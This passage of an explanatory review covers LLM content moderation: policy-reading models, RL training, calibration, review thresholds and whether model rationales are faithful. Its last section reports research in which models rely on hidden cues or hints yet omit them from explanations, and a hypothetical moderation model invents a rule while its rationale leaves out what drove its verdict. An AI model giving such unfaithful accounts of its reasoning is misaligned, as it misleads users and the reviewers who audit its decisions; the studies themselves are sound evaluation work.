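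GPT-4o is now an old model, so the table can't show how CoPE compares with current ones. The unseen policies were also new versions of familiar ones, covering the same harm areas as the training data. The researchers avoided rules that depend on an author's intentions or on facts outside the text, which would have excluded the classified-ads site's exception for registered animal shelters.

### Shieldstral and the yes-or-no question

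Mistral's Shieldstral, released in July 2026, is smaller still, with 3 billion parameters. It takes in an instruction that sets how strict to be, a question such as "Does this content promote violence?", and a text or image. The software looks at how strongly the model favours "yes" and "no" as its next word and turns the two values into a score between 0 and 1:

score = exp(yes) / (exp(yes) + exp(no))

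A score of 0.5 or more counts as a violation. Because the model produces one word and no reasoning, it is quick to run.

Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) trained Shieldstral on about 54 million examples, most of them from publicly available safety datasets that they had rewritten as questions. For another 4.4 million, an LLM turned a harmless text into a harmful one and wrote two questions about it, one whose answer was yes and one about a related harm whose answer was no. For example, a message urging someone to burn down a house while the occupants sleep might come with one question about physical violence and another about kidnapping, so the model could not answer both correctly just by recognising that the message was harmful.

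These pairs account for much of Shieldstral's ability to handle new categories. Before safety training, the base model flagged nothing. Training on the public data alone gave it an F1 of 0.61 on unfamiliar categories, and adding the pairs raised that to 0.84. The improvement came from recall, which rose from 46% to 95%, while precision fell from 91% to 76%. Blending the weights of three versions of the model recovered the lost precision and brought F1 to 0.89.

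For the final test, the researchers wrote a list of 52 harms whose names and boundaries differed from those in training. Shieldstral scored 0.91 on it, and the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard scored 0.94. Shieldstral's 0.91 is hard to reconcile with the 0.13 it scored on a random sample of Bluesky posts.

Part of the explanation is probably that violations were much rarer on Bluesky, where they made up under 3% of posts. They made up about 62% of the validation set, since a model that flagged nothing was right on only 38% of it, and the researchers built the test in much the same way. The tasks also differed. Calvi and colleagues asked one short question about each text, and most of the questions concerned types of harm that the training had touched on in some form. Majumdar and colleagues supplied Bluesky's whole policy and asked ten questions about every post, one for each label.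 If the model wrongly answered yes to 4% of the questions about harmless posts, and its errors were independent, it would flag about a third of those posts. It flagged 34% of the random sample.

### Reinforcement learning at Meta

The usual way to fine-tune a moderation model is to train it on many correctly labelled posts, but the labels are slow to produce. At Meta, policy writers first label a few hundred examples. Expert reviewers then need a couple of months of training before they can add a few hundred a week, and their labels often need several rounds of correction. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, tested whether Meta could use far fewer labels. They used small open models from Alibaba's Qwen family and three of Meta's real moderation tasks, which they did not name.

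In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts and software rewards the better ones. For each post, the model writes several answers, each with reasoning and a verdict, and each answer receives a reward R. The software then calculates how far the answer stands above or below the others:

advantage = (R − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of four answers earn 1 and the other two earn 0, their advantages are +1 and −1. If all four earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that post.

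When the model was rewarded only for correct verdicts, its reasoning shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, until it gave little more than the verdict. It appeared to make fewer factual errors, but mainly because it made fewer statements that could be wrong. Ordinary fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning preserved the form of its reasoning, but the model then increasingly gave plausible reasons that fit the correct verdict but had no basis in the policy.

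Liu and colleagues responded by giving equal weight to four rewards: a correct verdict, the required format, a suitable length, and sound reasoning, which another LLM or human annotators judged against a checklist. Compared with rewarding only the verdict and format, this raised F1 on one task from 0.49 to 0.61 for one model and from 0.47 to 0.60 for another. The uncertainty ranges are wide and overlap, though the two models improved by similar amounts. For the first model, the length reward did not improve F1 by itself, so the gain came from checking the reasoning.

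Performance grew along an S-shaped curve as the researchers added computing power. The main measure was recall at 90% precision. On one task, it rose from 17% with eight attempts per post to 65% with 64, then fell to 55% with 128. On another, it rose from 53% to 64% over the same range, with almost all of the gain coming by 32 attempts. Processing more text in training helped most at around 2.4 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read) and made little difference beyond twice that.

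The saving in labels was large. With a few hundred examples, reinforcement learning often matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning on tens of thousands. Liu and colleagues put the saving at more than tenfold in general and at a hundredfold in one experiment. In that experiment they ran an untrained model six times on each of 677 examples and kept the 61 on which its verdicts varied. Training on those 61 gave an F1 of 0.88, against 0.87 for the full set. The advantage formula suggests why, since a post that the model always gets right, or always gets wrong, teaches it little. (The paper's counts of easy, hard and disputed examples add up to 703, so at least one of them is wrong.)

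The experiment itself saved no labelling, because Meta had already labelled all 677 examples. But finding the posts on which a model gives conflicting answers requires no labels, so a platform could do that first and ask its experts to judge only those posts. The hundredfold figure comes from a single task, so a platform would be unwise to rely on it when budgeting.

Reasoning also made the models' confidence scores less useful. After reasoning to a conclusion, a model tends to give its final label a probability near 0 or 1, which leaves the platform little room to adjust its threshold. Liu and colleagues had the model give a first verdict, answer smaller questions about the evidence, and then decide again. On one task, this raised recall at 90% precision from 5% to 59%.

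The study shows that a platform may need far fewer labels to train a model for its current policy, but it didn't test what the model does when someone edits that policy.

### KuaiMod's daily retraining

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, retrains its model every day to keep up with changing rules. *VLM as Policy* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, KuaiMod, as a form of common law because it learns from past decisions. The model has 7 billion parameters and uses a video's frames, title, speech, on-screen text and viewers' comments.

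To build the training data, Kuaishou's moderators labelled videos collected over six months. A larger model, with 20 billion parameters, used each video and its label to explain why the label was right. It then rearranged the explanation into the order of a review: describe the video, look for violations, check whether the evidence is sufficient, consult the comments if it isn't, and give a verdict. Staff corrected the faulty explanations. The small model trained first on the good explanations, then on pairs of right and wrong answers to the same video, which taught it to prefer the right one.

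Kuaishou's researchers gave the larger model each label and had it write reasons to fit. Meta's researchers treated reasons produced this way as a failure, but they did help accuracy at Kuaishou, which fell from 92.4% to 86.7% without this step. The improvement doesn't show that the explanations accurately describe how the small model decides.

After launch, Kuaishou looks each day for videos where the model and viewers disagree, such as one that the model passed but many people reported. Human reviewers decide the correct label, since otherwise an organised group could train the model to suppress videos by reporting them. If a video was merely unpopular, the larger model writes an explanation of why it might upset people without breaking the rules. A few hundred such cases are enough for a daily update.

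The offline benchmark contains 1,000 videos, 422 of them violating. KuaiMod's accuracy was 92.4%, compared with 82.3% for another 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the same training videos and 76.2% for GPT-4o, which had no such training. KuaiMod caught 85% of the violating videos, and 97% of its flags were correct. But the benchmark leaves out most of the hard cases. The harmless videos came from a high-quality queue and had almost no dislikes, the violating ones had drawn heavy complaints, and the researchers kept only videos the annotators agreed on. The model could also read the comments, which a newly uploaded video doesn't have.

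The live test is better evidence. In two parts of its app, Kuaishou used KuaiMod to check videos with more than five reports and stopped promoting those that KuaiMod judged to break the rules. The rate of user reports was 24.3% lower in one part and 19.0% lower in the other than among users without the system, while time spent in the app barely changed. Viewers evidently saw less that they objected to. The test did not measure how many harmless videos Kuaishou stopped promoting, and since KuaiMod acted only after several complaints, the test provides little evidence of how well it would catch violations at upload.

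### When the policy changes

In *Case as Judge*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network, measured what happens to a fine-tuned model when the rules change. They collected 50,000 posts touching on hostility between men and women, which expert moderators sorted into four levels of risk. A revised policy with new exceptions then changed the labels of 10,000 posts. The table gives precision and recall, averaged over the four levels.

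| System | Original policy | Revised policy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5, policy in the prompt | 50% / 50% | 46% / 46% |
| Llama Guard | 59% / 59% | 50% / 50% |
| Qwen 3.5, fine-tuned | 77% / 77% | 65% / 66% |
| Library of past cases | 85% / 84% | 83% / 83% |

Fine-tuning raised the model's score by about 27 points under the original policy. The fine-tuned model lost about 12 points when the policy changed, but it still scored well above the same model working only from a prompt. On a subject this dependent on local judgement, training on thousands of slightly outdated examples worked better than prompting with an up-to-date description of the rules.

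The researchers' own system, CaseLaw, held up best. It finds the 16 most similar posts in a library of 40,000 past decisions and chooses a label by a vote among those that are similar enough. To change the policy, the platform relabels the affected cases and leaves the model unchanged. But if the revision affected the same share of the library as of the whole collection, that meant relabelling about 8,000 posts. The paper does not specify whether the fine-tuned model was also trained on the new labels. If it wasn't, the comparison partly measures the value of fresh labels, and retraining might have closed much of the gap.

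OpenAI also acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, its own policy-reading model, particularly on complex risks. A platform with a stable rule and many posts therefore has good reason to train a classifier for that rule. If the rule changes every few weeks, or the platform has only a few hundred labelled examples, a model that reads the policy is the better starting point.

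Large companies can afford to do both. Kuaishou has its own base models, experienced annotators and a pipeline that retrains daily, and TikTok has fine-tuned a moderation model. OpenAI has at times used as much as 16% of a new product's computing power for safety reasoning. A small forum can't do any of this, but it can download CoPE and run it on a single consumer graphics card.

Chakrabarti and colleagues argue that such models turn moderation from a machine-learning problem into a policy-writing one, which more people have the skills to solve. This is largely right about retraining but understates the remaining work, since their own policies took repeated rounds of testing and revision. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (March 2026) offered ready-made policies on teenagers' safety for use with gpt-oss-safeguard. These spare a small site much of the drafting,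 but a site that adopts them unchanged enforces OpenAI's rules instead of its own.

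## Which posts the model decides and which go to people

Whether a platform prompts a general model or trains its own, some verdicts will be wrong. The platform can limit the harm by acting only on the verdicts most likely to be right and sending doubtful posts to a human reviewer. To do that, it needs a score for how likely each verdict is to be right, as well as the verdict itself.

### From a verdict to a score

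A platform can get a score from any model that reveals its raw values for the next word, using the same formula as Shieldstral, which is known as the softmax. Suppose that, for the insulting caption under the crowd photograph, "yes" has a value of 3.1 and "no" a value of 1.9. With e as the constant 2.718, the formula gives:

score = e^3.1 / (e^3.1 + e^1.9) = 22.2 / (22.2 + 6.7) = 0.77

Only the gap between the two values matters, so 13.1 and 11.9 would give the same score. Some commercial models don't provide their raw values. A platform can prompt such a model for a numerical confidence rating, which tends to be a crude measure, or run it several times and count the yeses.

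A model is calibrated when its scores match the real shares of violations, so that 77% of posts scored 0.77 break the rules. The formula doesn't guarantee this, even though its scores look like probabilities. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. It groups posts into bands by score, takes the gap in each band between the average score and the true share of violations, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more posts. An error of zero means there is no gap in any band.

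In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, Yadav (2026) tested a cheap commercial model, anonymised as "System One", that returns probabilities instead of text. Yadav compared its scores for 142,658 online comments with the share of human raters who had called each comment toxic, and found a calibration error of 0.25. When the model scored a comment at 0.97, on average only 49% of raters had called it toxic. Yadav also found calibration errors between 0.05 and 0.19 in 14 leading models, but tested them on just 56 comments, which is too few to rank them.

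A platform can correct some of this afterwards with temperature scaling, which divides the raw values by a constant, chosen on labelled posts, before applying the softmax. Dividing by 2 would shrink the gap in the example from 1.2 to 0.6 and the score from 0.77 to 0.65. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of moderation models, reports that temperature scaling reduced the calibration error of every model tested and changed none of their verdicts. But it leaves yes-or-no scores in the same order, so a rude joke that outscored a real threat before scaling will still be ahead of it in the queue.

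AUROC measures how well a model's scores order posts. It is the chance that a randomly chosen violating post scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so random guessing would get 0.5. On a subset of Yadav's comments, Llama Guard 3 and two similar safety models scored between 0.57 and 0.72. At these scores, any threshold that catches most of the toxic comments will also catch many harmless ones.

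Models that reason before answering have another problem, noted earlier at Meta, which is that their scores bunch near 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues also had the model reason about each post several times and averaged the scores. On one task, four attempts raised recall at 90% precision by five percentage points, and further attempts added nothing. A single attempt at the same, more random setting had already gained three points, so averaging added only about two for four times the computing.

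### Choosing the thresholds

With usable scores, a platform can set two thresholds. It acts on posts above the upper one, leaves posts below the lower one alone, and sends everything in between to a reviewer. Where the thresholds belong depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Yadav sets out the costs for a post with probability *p* of being a violation:

| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Leave it up | *p* × cost of a missed violation |
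| Remove it | (1 − *p*) × cost of a wrong removal |
| Ask a reviewer | fixed cost of a review |

Suppose a platform assigns a loss of 10 to a missed violation, 5 to a wrong removal and 1 to a human review, and *p* is the probability that a post violates the rules. Leaving the post up has the lowest expected loss when 10*p* is less than 1, so the lower threshold is 0.1. Removing it has the lowest expected loss when 5(1 − *p*) is less than 1, so the upper threshold is 0.8. People review the posts in between. A platform with no reviewers would need only one threshold, at 5 / (5 + 10), or about 0.33. If the loss from a review were more than about 3.3, no posts would go to people, because letting the model decide would have a lower expected loss even for the most doubtful post.

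The arithmetic is easy, but someone has to estimate the harm of each kind of mistake, such as wrongly deleting a post about a protest, because it can't be looked up. The calculation also assumes that reviewers are right and that *p* is accurate. With System One's uncorrected scores, an upper threshold of 0.8 would remove many comments on which raters were evenly split. Meta avoids taking the scores at face value by choosing the threshold that gives the precision or recall it wants on a separate set of labelled posts.

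### The same 100,000 posts under two systems

The ModerationBench results show how much depends on these costs. On the random posts that Majumdar and colleagues labelled, the best model had a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.67, while Bluesky's own system had a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.12. If 100,000 posts arrived and 2.7% of them (2,700) broke the rules, the model would catch about 1,810 violations (0.67 × 2,700) at those rates. These would make up 55% of its flags, so it would flag about 3,290 posts.

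| | Best model | Bluesky's system |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 1,810 | 320 |
| Violations missed | 890 | 2,380 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 1,480 | 0 |

The model catches about 1,490 more violations and wrongly flags 1,480 more harmless posts, almost exactly one for one. The choice therefore depends on whether missing a violation or flagging a harmless post does more harm, and a platform might well decide differently for threats than for rudeness. The consequence of a flag also matters, since hiding a picture behind a warning does far less damage than suspending an account.

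If people check everything the model flags, they read 3,290 posts instead of 100,000 and can clear most of the 1,480 that are harmless. But they don't see the 890 violations the model missed. Lowering the model's threshold for flagging posts would send them some of these, along with many more harmless posts.

The zero in the table understates how often Bluesky flags posts wrongly, because its system flagged only a handful of the posts in that sample. Annotators for *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) judged that 83.7% of the posts Bluesky had labelled were harmful, the same share as in ModerationBench. At that precision, 320 correct flags would come with about 60 wrong ones. The same study found somewhat higher recall, at 22%.

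The best model can depend on how common harmful content is and how heavily errors are penalised. In *Safety-Flag*'s comparison of small open models, one of Alibaba's Qwen models did best under most conditions, but a much smaller model did best when harmful content was rare. A third did best only when harmful content was common and misses were heavily penalised.

### Five ways to combine a model with reviewers

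A platform can also have the model and reviewers look at the same post, rather than dividing posts between them. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (Thomas, Kelley and colleagues, 2024) compared five arrangements at Google, using 50,000 English comments that Google's reviewers had already judged. Of these, 40,000 broke rules on hate speech, violent extremism, harassment or election misinformation, and 10,000 broke none. The model was PaLM 2, now several generations old. For each comment, it received the policy and five similar comments with their verdicts.

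The model agreed with the human verdict on 90 to 91% of comments for three of the policies and on 98% for election misinformation. But when the researchers rechecked 500 of the human verdicts, they confirmed at least 90% of the violations under each policy and only 77% of the comments marked harmless. Of the comments marked harmless, they thought 8% broke a rule, and they could not judge 15% without seeing the conversation, which the original reviewers had been able to see.

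By moving the threshold on the probability of "yes", the researchers could use the same prompt for each arrangement.

| Arrangement | What the model does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-filtering | clears plainly harmless posts and passes on the rest | cleared 55–98% of harmless comments while passing on 99% of violations |
| Rapid escalation | acts on plain violations, or moves them to the front of the queue | caught 49–99.7% of violations at 95% precision |
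| Autonomous rating | decides every post | agreed with reviewers on 90–98% |
| Validation | judges the same posts as reviewers, with disagreements going to more people | disagreed with 7.4% of human verdicts |
| Assistance | highlights words for the reviewer, who decides | raised reviewers' precision by 11 points and recall by 9 in a live trial |

The first four results come from simulated queues in which half the comments were violations. In Google's trials, which used a live queue of posts reported by users, only about a tenth were violations. This difference matters most for rapid escalation. In the simulation, the model caught 61% of hate speech violations at 95% precision. With the same error rates and one violation in ten posts, its precision would be about 69%, so nearly a third of the posts it acted on would be harmless.

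Pre-filtering also did less well on live posts. Google ran the model silently alongside its reviewers on 2,700 reported posts over 30 days. At a threshold that kept 95% of violations, the model would have removed 41.5% of the queue, including about 46% of the harmless posts, compared with at least 85% of harmless posts at similar recall in the simulation. One likely reason is that a single prompt now had to cover more than 20 policies. In the earlier tests, putting just four policies in one prompt had lowered accuracy by 2 to 14 points, with the greatest loss on the last policy. For the live queue, the researchers therefore shortened the rules and deliberately made them too broad. A ban on dehumanising people for their race might become a ban on discussing a person's race at all. This is acceptable in a pre-filter because a reviewer still sees whatever the model doesn't clear, but a model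 that could delete posts by itself would wrongly remove many harmless ones with the same prompt.

To validate the results, the researchers reread 400 of the comments on which the model and the reviewer had disagreed. On hate speech, they agreed with the model in 49% of cases and with the reviewer in 43%. On violent extremism, they agreed with the reviewer in 50% of cases and with the model in 34%. One reviewer had apparently missed that "88" was a Nazi reference. These results suggest that disagreements are worth a third opinion, though this adds to the reviewers' work.

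The assistance trial provides the weakest evidence of the five. Reviewers volunteered, and Google compared their work over two weeks with highlighted keywords to their own work in the previous two weeks. No separate group worked without highlights over the same period, so other changes could explain some of the improvement. Review times did not change significantly. Thomas and colleagues also warn that such help may bias reviewers towards the model's answer.

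### Predicting the model's mistakes

Since 2024, platforms, most visibly Meta, have gone furthest in letting models rate posts on their own, while research has focused more on when a model should pass a post to a person. The model's default verdict is a poor guide to this, since even the best model in ModerationBench fell far short of the 95% recall that Google required of its pre-filter.

In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a second, much simpler model to predict whether an LLM's verdict was right. Most of the researchers work at Zefr, an advertising-technology company. The LLM could answer yes, no, "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition". The second model used the probabilities of these answers and the LLM's stated confidence to decide whether to call a human reviewer. The researchers also tried asking the LLM to reason before answering,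 but dropped this because it made the LLM more confident without making it better calibrated.

The two inconclusive answers distinguish inconclusive evidence from an unclear definition, which a single confidence score can't do. The advert from Hillside Rescue would be a case of inconclusive evidence, because the text doesn't show whether the shelter is registered, and a reviewer could check that. If the rule didn't say what counts as a shelter, the problem would be the definition, and the case should go to whoever writes the policy.

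GPT-4o mini made 150 errors on a test set of roughly 900 text judgements. A simple rule based on the gap between its two most likely answers sent 331 cases to reviewers, and the reported F1 scores imply that about 117 of these were errors. The trained predictor sent 148 cases, of which about 105 were errors by the same calculation, so it found nearly as many errors with less than half the reviews. Results on short videos in 12 languages were less consistent, and for several models the predictor was no better than the simple rule.

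Bachar and colleagues also report that the predictor cut costs by 71%, from $132 to $38, but this can't be right given their own prices. They put the cost of 150 uncorrected errors at $127, or about 85 cents each, and price a review at 64% of an error, or about 54 cents. The 148 reviews alone would cost about $80. Their formula counts the saving from each caught error twice, once by leaving the error out of the total and again by subtracting its cost. Without the double counting, the total is about $118 with the predictor and just over $200 with the simple rule. The predictor is still much cheaper than the simple rule, but only slightly cheaper than never asking a reviewer. Most platforms would probably assign a higher cost to a serious mistake, which would make reviews more likely to save money.

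### Easy cases and hard cases

All these methods judge a decision by whether it is correct. Huang (2024), in *Content Moderation by LLM*, argues that correctness is the wrong aim for the cases people care about most. When a post plainly breaks a rule or plainly doesn't, users reasonably expect a quick, correct answer. Other posts have no answer that everyone would accept. Judges dissented in 26 of the 43 free-speech cases that the US Supreme Court decided in the 20 years to mid-2024.

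Huang gives four conditions that can make a case hard. The facts or context may be unclear. "Cheesehead" is a friendly name for a Green Bay Packers fan, but a Dutch reader may know it as a wartime slur. The rule may be vague, as when Facebook banned "support" for dangerous individuals without defining it. Two rules may conflict. Facebook removed the famous photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam because it banned child nudity, then restored it for its historical importance. A rule's wording may also defeat its purpose. Facebook removed a comment that called another user a "cowardly bot" because its rules forbade negative claims about character. The Oversight Board agreed that the comment broke the rule but overturned the removal, citing Facebook's values and human rights law.

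Huang thinks that in hard cases a platform earns acceptance by giving good reasons and letting users take part in the decision. LLMs should therefore not replace the classifiers that handle easy cases cheaply or the experts who decide hard ones. They would be more useful for telling easy cases from hard ones, writing explanations, finding context for reviewers and helping users contest decisions.

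The point about hard cases is sound, and the ModerationBench posts on which the graders could not agree support it. Huang's view of easy cases is less convincing now. Huang assumes that older software already handles them adequately, but Bluesky's system missed most violations, and it is hard to believe that nearly all of those were difficult. Huang also considered LLMs too slow and expensive for routine posts, but System One judges a comment in about a tenth of a second for $0.000025.

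The proposal to use LLMs for sorting depends on whether they can help identify hard cases. Huang suggests that a case is probably hard if a model is highly uncertain about it, and that disagreement between a model and a human moderator is another sign of a hard case.

### Can a model tell which cases are hard?

Yadav tested the claim about uncertainty directly, using raters' votes to identify the quarter of comments that people disagreed about most. System One was no less confident about these than about the rest, with an AUROC of 0.46, slightly worse than chance. The model was often most confident about sarcasm and coded insults, where raters were divided. For example, it gave a score of 0.96 to a comment thanking someone for demonstrating their "lack of a functioning brain", which 59% of raters had called toxic.

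Yadav got a better signal by asking six narrower questions, such as whether the comment was a threat, an insult or obscene, and averaging how undecided the answers were. This raised the AUROC to 0.75, but the sample was chosen to include many disputed comments. On a smaller set of 435 comments, the AUROC rose only from 0.56 to 0.61. An open OpenAI model improved from 0.58 to 0.66 on the same set. Older toxicity classifiers did better with their ordinary confidence scores, reaching up to 0.77, though some of them had been trained on these comments.

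When Yadav weighted mistakes by how bad they were, System One's ordinary confidence was still better than the six questions at picking out the automatic decisions most worth checking. A disputed post need not be a difficult decision for the platform. If a missed violation counts as ten times as bad as a wrong removal, removing a post that splits raters evenly is much better for the platform than leaving it up. The platform may then have little reason to pay for a review, though a user who thinks the post was a joke will disagree.

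A platform that sends only low-confidence posts to people will therefore miss many of the posts its users argue about. It will also miss the model's confident errors unless reviewers regularly check a random sample of the posts the model decided alone.

Disagreement between models looks like a more promising sign of a hard case, since the posts that two models disagreed on in ModerationBench also divided the researchers. Comparing two models also costs less than having a person judge every post to see whether the model agrees. But the ModerationBench comparison used posts that Bluesky had already moderated, and two models can agree on a post that would divide people.

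### Predicting disagreement between moderators

In *Venire*, Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024) tried to predict when human moderators would disagree. In two earlier audits of large subreddits, two moderators reviewing the same comment disagreed in 13% and 23% of cases. Since one moderator usually decides alone, nobody notices most of these disagreements. The Venire system recommends some cases for a vote by several moderators.

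Venire uses BERT, a small language model that predates today's LLMs. Given a comment and a moderator's identity, it predicts how that moderator would rule. It repeats this for the whole team, then calculates the chance that two moderators picked at random would disagree. It can learn from an ordinary moderation log, in which each comment has only one decision, because it learns each moderator's habits separately.

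The researchers paid 34 people to apply a rule against rudeness from r/ChangeMyView, a debating community. The model then predicted whether at least five people in a group of six would agree about a comment. It was right 62% of the time, as were people who made the same prediction. The reported precision and recall imply that groups reached this level of agreement on about 61% of comments, so always predicting agreement would have been almost as accurate. The model's ranking was somewhat better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.63.

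Even so, Venire made decisions more consistent in simulations. The best method called for more votes when the first moderator's ruling differed from the majority the model predicted. On a large set of toxicity ratings, sending just over 30% of cases to a panel gave nearly the same consistency as sending all of them. With the r/ChangeMyView rule, about 60% of cases had to go to a panel, which would be a heavy burden for volunteers.

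Choosing the cases with the highest predicted disagreement did not improve consistency. If moderators are evenly split on a comment, a second or third vote is about as likely to come from one side as the other. Extra votes work well for correcting a moderator who departs from what most colleagues would do, but they can't settle a dispute about the rule. This supports Huang's view that hard cases need something other than a more accurate verdict. Three of the eight moderators the researchers interviewed at the start thought finding such disputes could lead a team to revise its rules.

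Six moderators then tried Venire on real cases. Most found it helpful, and five said its predictions influenced whether they called for a panel. Four also took a prediction that matched their own judgment as a reason not to call one. That saves work, but it could hide a disagreement whenever the model and the moderator make the same mistake. One moderator interviewed earlier also raised the problem of delay, saying that a decision that takes three days hardly matters because everyone has moved on from the post by then.

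### Limiting the model to certain kinds of post

A platform can decide in advance which kinds of post the model may handle, instead of judging the model's confidence post by post. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* with 240 crowdworkers and a toxicity classifier that predates current LLMs. Participants searched comments, looked at the model's predictions and chose keywords that marked where it seemed reliable. The model could report a comment only if it contained one of the keywords and the model judged it toxic.

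The researchers tested the classifier, which was trained on Wikipedia comments, on comments from both Wikipedia and Reddit. On Reddit, its precision was only 58% even with the threshold raised to 0.93, so a stricter threshold could not make it reliable. Adding the participants' keywords raised precision on both sites, and on Wikipedia the combination also beat keyword rules used without a model. One of the most productive keywords on Wikipedia was "you", which would be useless as a rule by itself but worked because the model could distinguish a personal attack from ordinary conversation.

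On Reddit, the combination was no better than the keywords alone. Showing participants the words the model relied on most made the results worse, probably because it led them to choose common swear words that Reddit users often write without hostility. Having people choose where to use a model helps only if the model suits the site. The researchers had already seen this when they ran a version of the classifier on a subreddit and the moderators asked them to turn it off because it reported too many harmless comments.

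With an LLM, a platform could choose which posts the model decides by the rule they may have broken, instead of by keyword. Bluesky already divides the work by rule, leaving rudeness, intolerance and threats to people. Google's test of PaLM 2 suggests that the model might have handled election misinformation, where it could catch 97% of violations at 99% precision. On hate speech and harassment, no threshold reached 99% precision, even when violations made up half the comments, so reviewers would have kept those decisions.

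## What the model's explanations are worth

When an LLM removes a post or sends it to a reviewer, the platform's software can pass on the model's reasons with the verdict. Advocates count these written reasons among the main advantages of LLMs over classifiers. Kath and colleagues expect the reasons to make reviewers more consistent and give users more information during an appeal.

Suppose the classified-ads site's model removes the Hillside Rescue advert and gives this rationale:

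> The advert violates rule 4 because it offers two live kittens. The exception covers only registered shelters, which must state their registration number. The advert gives no number, so the exception does not apply.

The rationale cites the right rule, describes the advert accurately and reaches a conclusion that follows from its premises. It is still wrong, because the model made up a requirement, absent from the site's rules, that shelters state a number. Hillside Rescue is also registered.

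A reviewer with 30 seconds to spare needs the rationale to show which fact would settle the case, here whether the shelter is on the register. The shelter needs to know what it can dispute or change. An outside auditor looking at thousands of removals needs to know whether the model really removes such adverts because of missing numbers. In this case the model may instead have reacted to the £60 fee, which looks like a sale price and which the rationale doesn't mention.

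According to *ConsisGuard* (2026), a moderation rationale must apply the policy correctly, and the verdict must follow from the rationale. The Hillside rationale fails because it misstates the policy. Others contradict their own verdict. In one example from *SMARTER* (2025), a Llama model explained that a post demeaned gay people and met the definition of hate speech, then labelled the post "Normal". A reviewer would spot that mistake at once. But a rationale could meet both conditions and still not tell the auditor what caused the verdict.

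### Changing the post

A rationale is faithful if the reasons it states are the ones that produced the verdict. Nobody can establish this just by reading the rationale. The simplest test is to change the input and run the model again, for example with the £60 fee deleted from the advert. If the verdict changes to "does not violate", the fee affected the original verdict even though the rationale didn't mention it.

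Models have often failed tests of this kind. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) traces them back to 2023, when Turpin and colleagues showed that models relied on hidden cues to reach an answer but left them out of their explanations. Models trained to reason at length did little better. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) summarises later work in which these models mentioned a hint they had used in only 1 to 20% of cases.

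In *HateXScore*, Hu and Lee (2026) built a similar test for hate speech. Their software finds the words that an explanation quotes from a post, masks them, and has the model rate the post again. If the probability of hate drops from 0.90 to 0.25, the quotation scores 0.65, the size of the drop. They tested seven models on six datasets in English, Chinese and Korean. On openly hateful posts, GPT-4o did best, while Mistral 7B and the smallest Gemma model often quoted irrelevant words even though their labels were fairly accurate. The test can be too harsh. If a post contains two slurs and the explanation quotes only one, masking it may barely change the probability, even though that slur was a good reason to label the post hateful.

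Another approach is to ask the model what change to the text would reverse its verdict, then make the change and check whether the verdict reverses. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) says that the second verdict must come from a fresh session, because seeing its earlier answer may bias the model. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, ran this test on ten open models with 1 billion to just over 70 billion parameters. The tasks were judging whether film reviews were positive and whether one sentence followed from another. Each doubling in model size went with a rise of about 12 percentage points in the share of edits that reversed the model's own verdict.

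Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the model to identify its key reasons before making the edit. The explanations then looked better, because the edits were smaller and closer to the words that people had marked as important. But the edits reversed the verdict less often, so the explanations described the model's behaviour less well.

None of these tasks was moderation, but the method would suit users whose posts have been removed. If the model suggested that adding a registration number would make the Hillside advert acceptable, the site could add one to a copy and run the model on it before passing on the advice. If the copy passed, the shelter would know how to get its advert back, even though the rules never required the number.

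### Removing or editing the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they give a verdict. Basu and Chakraborty removed one sentence of that reasoning at a time and checked whether the answer changed. They tested 16 leading models, though not all of them on every task. On the task of labelling short film reviews as positive or negative, removing a sentence changed GPT-5.4's answer 0.1% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6's about 15% of the time, and OpenAI's o4-mini's 88% of the time.

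Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning "decorative" when it neither improves accuracy nor contains steps that matter. The term may be too strong for some of these cases. For a review that read "very, very slow", GPT-5.4 wrote five sentences that all pointed to a negative label, so removing one left four that supported the same answer. Likewise, if a post breaks a rule in three ways, deleting one of the three reasons from the model's explanation should not change the decision to remove the post.

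Basu and Chakraborty's follow-up supports this reading. They wrote reviews with conflicting cues, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story, and compared them with reviews that contained a single cue. For three models whose reasoning had mattered little, removing a sentence of the reasoning changed the answer 28–35% of the time, up from 3–18%. Moderation cases where a rule conflicts with its exception are more like the conflicting reviews, so reasoning may matter more there than for obvious insults. Telling a model to explain why each step was necessary made almost no difference. For one DeepSeek model, the figure on ordinary reviews went from 14% to 15%.

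Editing a sentence in a model's explanation can reveal more than deleting it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gives an arithmetic example in which someone buys three apples and the researchers change the three to a seven in the model's working. The model may continue as before, correct the error, or follow it to a wrong total. The first two outcomes give the same final answer, but only in the second has the model evidently used the text. An auditor who checked only whether the verdict changed could not tell these two outcomes apart.

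The most direct evidence from moderation comes from small models that screen chatbot conversations. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained two versions of the same 1.2-billion-parameter Llama model on the same 127,465 examples. One learned to write its reasoning and then a verdict, and the other learned to give only the verdict. Both had an average F1 of 0.814. When Na had a reasoning model write its reasoning again from scratch, the majority verdict changed on only about 5% of inputs.

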